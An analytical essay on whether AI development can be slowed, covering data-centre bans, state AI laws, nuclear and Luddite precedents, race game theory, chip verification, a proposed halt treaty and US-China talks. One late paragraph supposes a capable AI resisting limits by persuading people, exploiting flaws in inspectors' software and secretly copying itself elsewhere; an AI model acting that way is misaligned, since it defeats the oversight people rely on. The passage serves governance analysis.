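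Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $740 billion between them in 2026, by figures that Fortune published in October. The $198 billion of disrupted projects looks like more than a quarter of this, but the two sums measure different things:

- A project's value covers its whole construction, often several years, whereas the $740 billion is for one year.
- A delay counts as much as a cancellation. A $10 billion project that loses six months adds $10 billion to the total.
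- The four companies invest all over the world, and partly in other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. The disrupted projects are all American, and other developers may own them.
- Developers sometimes propose several sites for one data centre, so the total can include projects that nobody would have built.

If the disrupted projects would have taken four years to build, they represent about $50 billion a year, or 7% of the companies' planned spending, and less if many were only delayed. The count could also be too low, because it excludes projects that developers never propose in hostile counties.

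Governments have begun to act on a larger scale. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state permits for any data centre that draws 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium on such permits. The threshold is about one twenty-fifth of what Colossus 2 draws, so the pause covers every site large enough to matter for training frontier models. Abbott's pause in Texas affected about 1,800 planned data centres, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). But the campaign group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state then shut down its automatic system for granting them.

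Developers are challenging local data-centre bans in court. Hill County was among the first counties in Texas to impose a one-year ban on building data centres in its rural areas, but it withdrew the ban after a developer sued. According to TechRadar, similar lawsuits might fail against a statewide pause because they mostly dispute local officials' powers.

### Whether the projects simply move

*How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that some analysts expect blocked data centre projects to move to other states. Developers have many places to go, since the more than 300 American towns, cities and counties with bans or moratoriums make up less than 1% of the country's roughly 39,000 local governments. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects state rules to divide the country into areas open to new data centres and areas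 that aren't.

But moving takes time, and most of those 39,000 places don't have a gigawatt of spare electricity. The places that do are often the ones now turning against data centres. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. Some places have also passed moratoriums before receiving a proposal. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes how Harpersville, Alabama, passed one for six months because developers had approached its neighbours. Independence County, Arkansas, passed one that lasts until 2031.

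The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that opposition to data centres is typical of large construction projects in America, since solar farms and apartment buildings meet about as much. If he is right, we can learn little about AI from the protests. They could still slow it, since local opposition has made housing scarce in many American cities. But Americans still build apartments and solar farms, which suggests that this kind of opposition raises costs more often than it stops an industry.

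Even a large loss of capacity would buy surprisingly little time while the total grows so fast. If opponents permanently removed a share c of the world's AI compute, and the rest kept growing by a factor of g each year, the delay in years would be:

delay = ln(1 ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ ln g

If AI compute keeps growing 2.6 times a year, as it has recently, losing 10% of it would delay the industry by about 1.3 months, losing 25% by 3.6 months, and losing half by less than nine months. A lasting reduction in growth would cause a much longer delay. If capacity only doubled each year, AI chips would match the middle estimate of the computing power of all human brains in late 2033 instead of 2031.

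Local opponents would have to keep up the pressure for years, in many places at once, to slow AI. Their moratoriums also leave existing data centres running, and developers can keep improving their software on the chips they already have.

### When the companies ask to slow down

In October 2025 thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The campaign group behind it, the Future of Life Institute (2025), reported the same month that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, yet a majority also expected someone to build superhuman AI. The statement had no legal force, and the frontier labs continued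 their work.

Eleven months later, in September 2026, Amodei, the head of one of those labs, made a similar request, calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. Only 26% of Americans in Politico's poll thought the industry's warnings were a marketing stunt, though a sceptic could suspect a trick, since a joint slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead.

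That month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed its plans to sell shares to the public, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). But it had planned the release for October, and by November the public had GPT-6.2 Astra instead. A company can also still use a cancelled model internally to build the next one.

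President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". At the end of September he met the AI companies' leaders at the White House, where they signed a voluntary agreement to have their models reviewed internally and externally, which a company could leave with few consequences.

A firmer agreement between the companies might be illegal. American antitrust law restricts deals in which competitors limit what they sell, and a promise by rivals to delay their best models could look like such a deal, as Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) notes. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had already made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported that month. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption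 for safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Congress could remove the problem by ordering a slowdown, since the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

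Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) he argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also expects it to push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This can make a model much better at solving problems but no better at predicting text, so a lab could obey the limit and still build a far more powerful model. The objection is serious, but it applies to the choice of measure rather than the idea of a limit. The proposal's bigger weakness is that no lab has to accept it.

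### What the law can stop

Three American states have passed laws specifically for frontier AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties these laws impose.

| State law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
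| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws force companies to reveal information they might prefer to hide. A state can punish a developer that conceals a serious incident, and an auditor may notice when a company breaks its own safety rules. Opponents need such information to persuade voters and courts.

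None of the three laws requires a licence to train a model or limits how capable a model may be. A company that publishes its framework and reports its incidents on time may still build superintelligence. The fines are also small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies.

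In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had also introduced a national moratorium on data centres. Congress had passed neither by early December. Anthropic has circulated a much milder bill, which leaked in October. It would let the government block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part about state laws.

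Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They will have a friendlier majority, but Trump can veto whatever it passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. A federal ban before 2029 is unlikely unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote against him. By the earliest forecasts, a ban in 2029 or later would come too late to stop expert-level AI. States can act sooner, but a developer barred from training a model in one state can train it in another.

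### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Many used machines themselves, and they objected to employers who used new ones to cut wages or make shoddy goods, though they are often remembered as people who hated technology. They had their skills, large hammers and neighbours who kept quiet about them, but most could not vote, and trade unions were illegal.

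Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Some employers in Nottinghamshire raised wages for a while, but in Yorkshire the Luddites failed completely. The croppers there finished woollen cloth by hand with heavy shears. The historian E. P. Thompson cites a count in which mechanical shears in the county rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then more than a third of the 3,378 croppers had no work.

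The Luddites attacked machines that owners could replace, and had no influence over the law that protected those machines. Today's opponents of data centres have much better ways to win because they can vote, sue and get permits refused. Violence would lose them that advantage by giving governments a reason to treat the movement as criminal. Tom's Hardware reports that some local officials have already faced death threats and gunfire over data-centre projects.

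### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power are a more encouraging example for people who want to slow AI. A reactor, like a large data centre, needs a site, permits, a grid connection and a lot of borrowed money. Delay was a powerful tactic because the owner had to pay interest for years before the plant could sell electricity.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how a local government could stop a nearly finished project. Federal rules required an emergency plan, but in 1983 Suffolk County refused to take part in one because it had concluded that Long Island could not be evacuated safely. The state's governor supported the county. The owner finished the plant, at a cost of about $6 billion, but in 1989 agreed to close it before it had operated commercially. In Austria, 50.5% of voters rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and the country never switched on the reactor it had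 just built.

American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, most of them in the 1970s and 1980s. Protests were only one of the causes. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than expected, interest rates were high, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened the public and led to stricter rules. France faced large protests too, yet built enough reactors to supply about 70% of its electricity. Its central government controlled planning and gave local opponents far fewer ways to block a plant.

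Nuclear opponents also had advantages that opponents of AI lack. Every American reactor needs a federal licence, so regulators could delay one by asking for changes, but nobody needs a licence to train a model. Stopping a reactor ends its output, whereas stopping AI training in one country doesn't prevent people there from using models trained elsewhere. German protesters also had far more time. They occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975 and prevented its construction, but Germany did not close its last reactors until 2023.

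Even a closed nuclear plant can reopen if demand for its electricity is strong enough. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power for its data centres from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had shut down in 2019.

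## Whether governments could agree to limit AI

A national ban on training more capable models lets countries without one take the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. An effective limit therefore needs at least the United States and China to take part. Whether competition would rule out such an agreement, as Vinge thought, depends on what leaders expect the winner to get.

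### Two versions of the race

Suppose countries A and B each choose between racing to build superintelligence and restraining themselves, and both expect the winner to be able to control it. In the table, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

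A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back do little to change this, because each side gains by breaking them.

Now suppose both leaders see a 20% chance that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it, an outcome worth -10 to each country. Racing alone is then worth 2 (80% of 5, minus 20% of 10), and the other outcomes that involve a race get worse in the same way.

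| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races, because it then faces the danger either way and might at least win. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will too.

With these invented numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the expected chance of losing control passes 13%. At 20%, A should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that B will too. At 30%, it needs to be only 22% sure. Leaders who fear AI more therefore need less trust in each other, but both have to fear it. If B's leader is confident of controlling superintelligence, B will race whatever A does, and A will race in response.

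### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that even people who favour a race should see it as a trust dilemma. The usual argument for racing is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and point out three dangers that follow from it:

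- **War.** A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the rival project before it is finished. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If spies can get in, they can steal the model, and if they can't, an attack becomes more tempting.
- **Loss of control.** One country could get so far ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it.
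- **Concentrated power.** A small group in charge of a system that can defeat foreign armies could also overpower its own country's courts and voters.

A country must avoid all three to win anything worth having. If it had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each, it would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding all three.

A government can understand the risk of losing control of superintelligence and still race to build it. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, they will build superintelligence. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision.

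The argument is strong against anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower every army but sees little danger in building it. It is weaker against leaders who expect AI to bring a large but gradual advantage, because all three dangers are then less severe. It also assumes that leaders are well informed and put their country's survival first.

### The case for keeping a lead

People who think the leader in AI must keep its lead expect that lead to become permanent once AI does most AI research. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. Under this doctrine, a leader that pauses at that point may give up its only chance to decide how the world is run.

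Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States should first make certain that it will win the AI race and then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and stay out of China's affairs. He expects China to negotiate seriously only when it knows that it can't win.

That is a plausible description of bargaining, but the timing is dangerous because, as Aschenbrenner recognises, a country that has just realised it will lose has the most reason to attack. The plan also depends on the winner controlling its own superintelligence. If that is doubtful, a longer lead is useful mainly because it gives the leader time to work on safety, and a leader who is afraid of being overtaken won't want to use the time that way.

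President Trump mostly talks as if he supports this view. In September 2026 he said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### How inspectors could check a limit

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to make or hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments could therefore record each chip as it leaves the factory. China is trying to build its own supply chain, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

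Large data centres are also visible from space, along with their cooling equipment and power lines. Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals can already see these data centres, so counting them reveals no secrets.

Developers could also report their training runs. The European Union already requires them to notify it of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors could check a report against the amount of computation the developer's chips could have done, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of time. An H100 running at half its peak rate does about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, 16 of them would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre, could do it in about eleven minutes.

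Inspectors would therefore have to know what a large data centre is doing as well as where it is. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. To tell these uses apart, inspectors might need access that also exposes commercial or military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this problem the main reason arms-control treaties are rare.

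Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be manageable because a superintelligence project would be separate from the ordinary economy. Such a separation looks less likely in 2026, when the companies that train the most capable models also serve more than a billion people. Governments could require separate buildings for training and for serving customers, but the companies could then no longer freely move chips between the two.

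### A treaty to halt development

Researchers have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and his co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have written a much stricter one. The United States and China would lead it, and its main rules would be:

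- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make violations harder to detect. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars are exempt.
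- Members restrict chip exports to countries outside the treaty, impose sanctions on violators and, if everything else fails, disrupt their projects.

People could keep using existing models, but the limit is low enough to prevent anyone from training a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

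One objection is that governments could abuse the power to track chips and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This answer will persuade only readers who think someone is likely to build one soon.

Another objection is that the treaty leaves the chips intact, so a country that quit could start training at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give everyone else a decade's warning. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept.

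The most serious problem has grown since they wrote. They planned for a halt before AI could do much AI research, and say that later governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up that research considerably. Under the treaty, a company could tell inspectors that its chips were only serving an existing model while it used that model to design a better one.

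### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a moratorium would be ineffective without verification. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Countries could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres.

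Deterrence can work without trust because the threat of sabotage lowers the expected value of racing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If sabotage succeeds with probability s and a sabotaged project is worth nothing, the expected value of racing alone is 5 × (1 − s), which is less than 3 when s exceeds 40%.

But to sabotage a rival's AI project in time, a country has to detect it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detection is harder than the inventors of this deterrence scheme admit. Satellites can show a new data centre, but not a better training method. And if AI research speeds itself up, the country may have only months to act after the first clear warning.

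Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that security would have to be good enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, yet poor enough for foreign governments to watch the project and break in. They rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high, because a country whose data centre explodes may retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival used AI to gain permanent dominance. They argue that governments will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree in advance on what would provoke it. This is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors discovered how far the programme had advanced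 only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A limit on training compute restricts what a model costs to make rather than what it can do. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

equivalent compute = cap × g^t

If training were capped at 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a developer could train, within the cap, a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start, or 243 (3⁵) times the cap.

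The factor of three comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly factor between 5.3 and 1.8. The current rate may be higher. METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic, but it measured benchmark scores rather than efficiency. If the doubling also applied to efficiency, the factor would be nine.

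| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 3 years | Gain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 6 | 19 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 5.3 | 5.3 | 149 | about 4,200 |
| 9 | 9 | 729 | about 59,000 |

To hold ability constant, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rose. At the middle rate, the MIRI treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would shrink to one after two and a half years. After five years it would be a fifteenth of one, which is less computing power than a good gaming computer has. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

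A strict limit would probably slow these gains because researchers need large experiments to find and test new methods. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the biggest improvements since 2012 appear only at large scale. A low cap may therefore last longer than the table suggests, but no cap on training lasts indefinitely.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, leave even less time. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

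Three months is much less than the lead of at least a year that Trump described, though American labs also have stronger models they haven't released. If a limit applied only to American companies, Chinese developers could soon offer the world models as good as the American ones. Chinese progress might then slow, since part of its speed probably comes from copying methods that the leaders have shown to work. A limit imposed after a dangerous model is released comes too late for that model, because nobody can recall the copies.

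### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations.

Later that month Xi visited Washington, and both governments published statements on what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. The governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold another exchange in November and create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI,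 but the Chinese statement still uses "AI".

In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If they do, their experts may start to agree about the dangers. Both sides would need that agreement to escape the prisoner's dilemma.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

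| Meeting in 2026 | What officials said | What the governments wrote down |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | Xi wanted AI always under human control, and Trump refused to slow down | a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Bessent reported an agreement on military decisions, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" | a Chinese account promising more cooperation on AI |

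Neither government has explained how the military AI agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the White House published the earlier one.

The US and Chinese leaders have not agreed to limit how capable an AI either country may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump said afterwards that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump also said that both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

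The small steps may still be the right ones for now. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the talks to technical matters such as cybersecurity and unreliable systems, rather than attempting anything like an arms-control deal. An incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it could not stop an AI race.

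### Three earlier treaties

Rival governments have agreed to give up dangerous technologies before, with very different results.

| Treaty | How easy to check | Cost of restraint | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | very hard, and it provided no routine inspections | low for countries with nuclear weapons | the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale |
| Partial Nuclear Test Ban, 1963 | easy from a distance | moderate, since underground tests remained legal | very good among members, but France and China stayed out |
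| Montreal Protocol, 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | fairly easy, with few producers and measurable gases | moderate at first, then low as substitutes improved | members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals |

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people after the country had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. The cheating went on for years, even though the Soviet Union would have given up little by complying, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

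The negotiators of the test ban avoided the problem by banning only what they could check. Nuclear explosions in the air leave fallout that other countries can detect, but in 1963 it was hard to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban. Both countries kept using underground tests to develop new weapons for decades.

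The Montreal Protocol had the best results because it gave countries more reason to join. Members restricted trade in the chemicals it controlled with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poor ones pay for substitutes. Monitoring also worked. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

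Other countries can see much of what a large training run requires, just as they could detect atmospheric nuclear tests. Research into better algorithms is harder to detect because, as with biological weapons work, a few people can do it in an ordinary building. A treaty that limited only training would therefore be easier to enforce, but developers would put more effort into algorithms, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

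The greatest difference is how much countries would give up by limiting AI. Refrigerators work without the gases that the Montreal Protocol banned, but there is no obvious substitute for a general-purpose AI that does scientific research and writes most of a company's software. Specialised systems might replace part of it. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, for example, is useful even though it can't plan or write code, and the MIRI treaty would allow systems like it.

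### Why an early limit is easier

The test ban took about five years to negotiate. The Montreal Protocol was signed a little over two years after the first report of the ozone hole. If governments began now and matched the Montreal Protocol's pace, they would sign a treaty on AI in the spring of 2029. The AI Futures Project expects expert-level AI before then, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to surpass professionals in every non-physical occupation only long afterward.

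Delay makes some limits much harder to impose than others. A ban on training new models would let hospitals and banks keep the AI they already use. But once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to limit how people run it. If that model schedules surgery, balances the electricity grid and processes payments, switching it off could kill people, and the organisations that rely on it will oppose the decision.

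A sufficiently capable AI with aims of its own might also resist a limit. It could argue against the limit in millions of conversations, find flaws in the software that inspectors rely on, or copy itself to computers they don't know about. Governments would face no such resistance from an AI that hadn't been built yet.

Governments rarely act before they have clear evidence of harm, and for AI the clearest evidence might come from a system that is already hard to stop. Barnett and Scher suggest first building an "off switch", the laws, inspectors and chip records that governments would need in order to halt development. Leaders could agree to build it even if they disagree about whether they will ever use it. It would shorten the delay between deciding to halt development and halting it, but it would not bind a country that later refused to stop.

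Even this gets harder with time, because inspectors would have to find the chips companies have already bought. If AI computing power keeps growing 2.6 times a year, they would have nearly seven times as much to find in two years.
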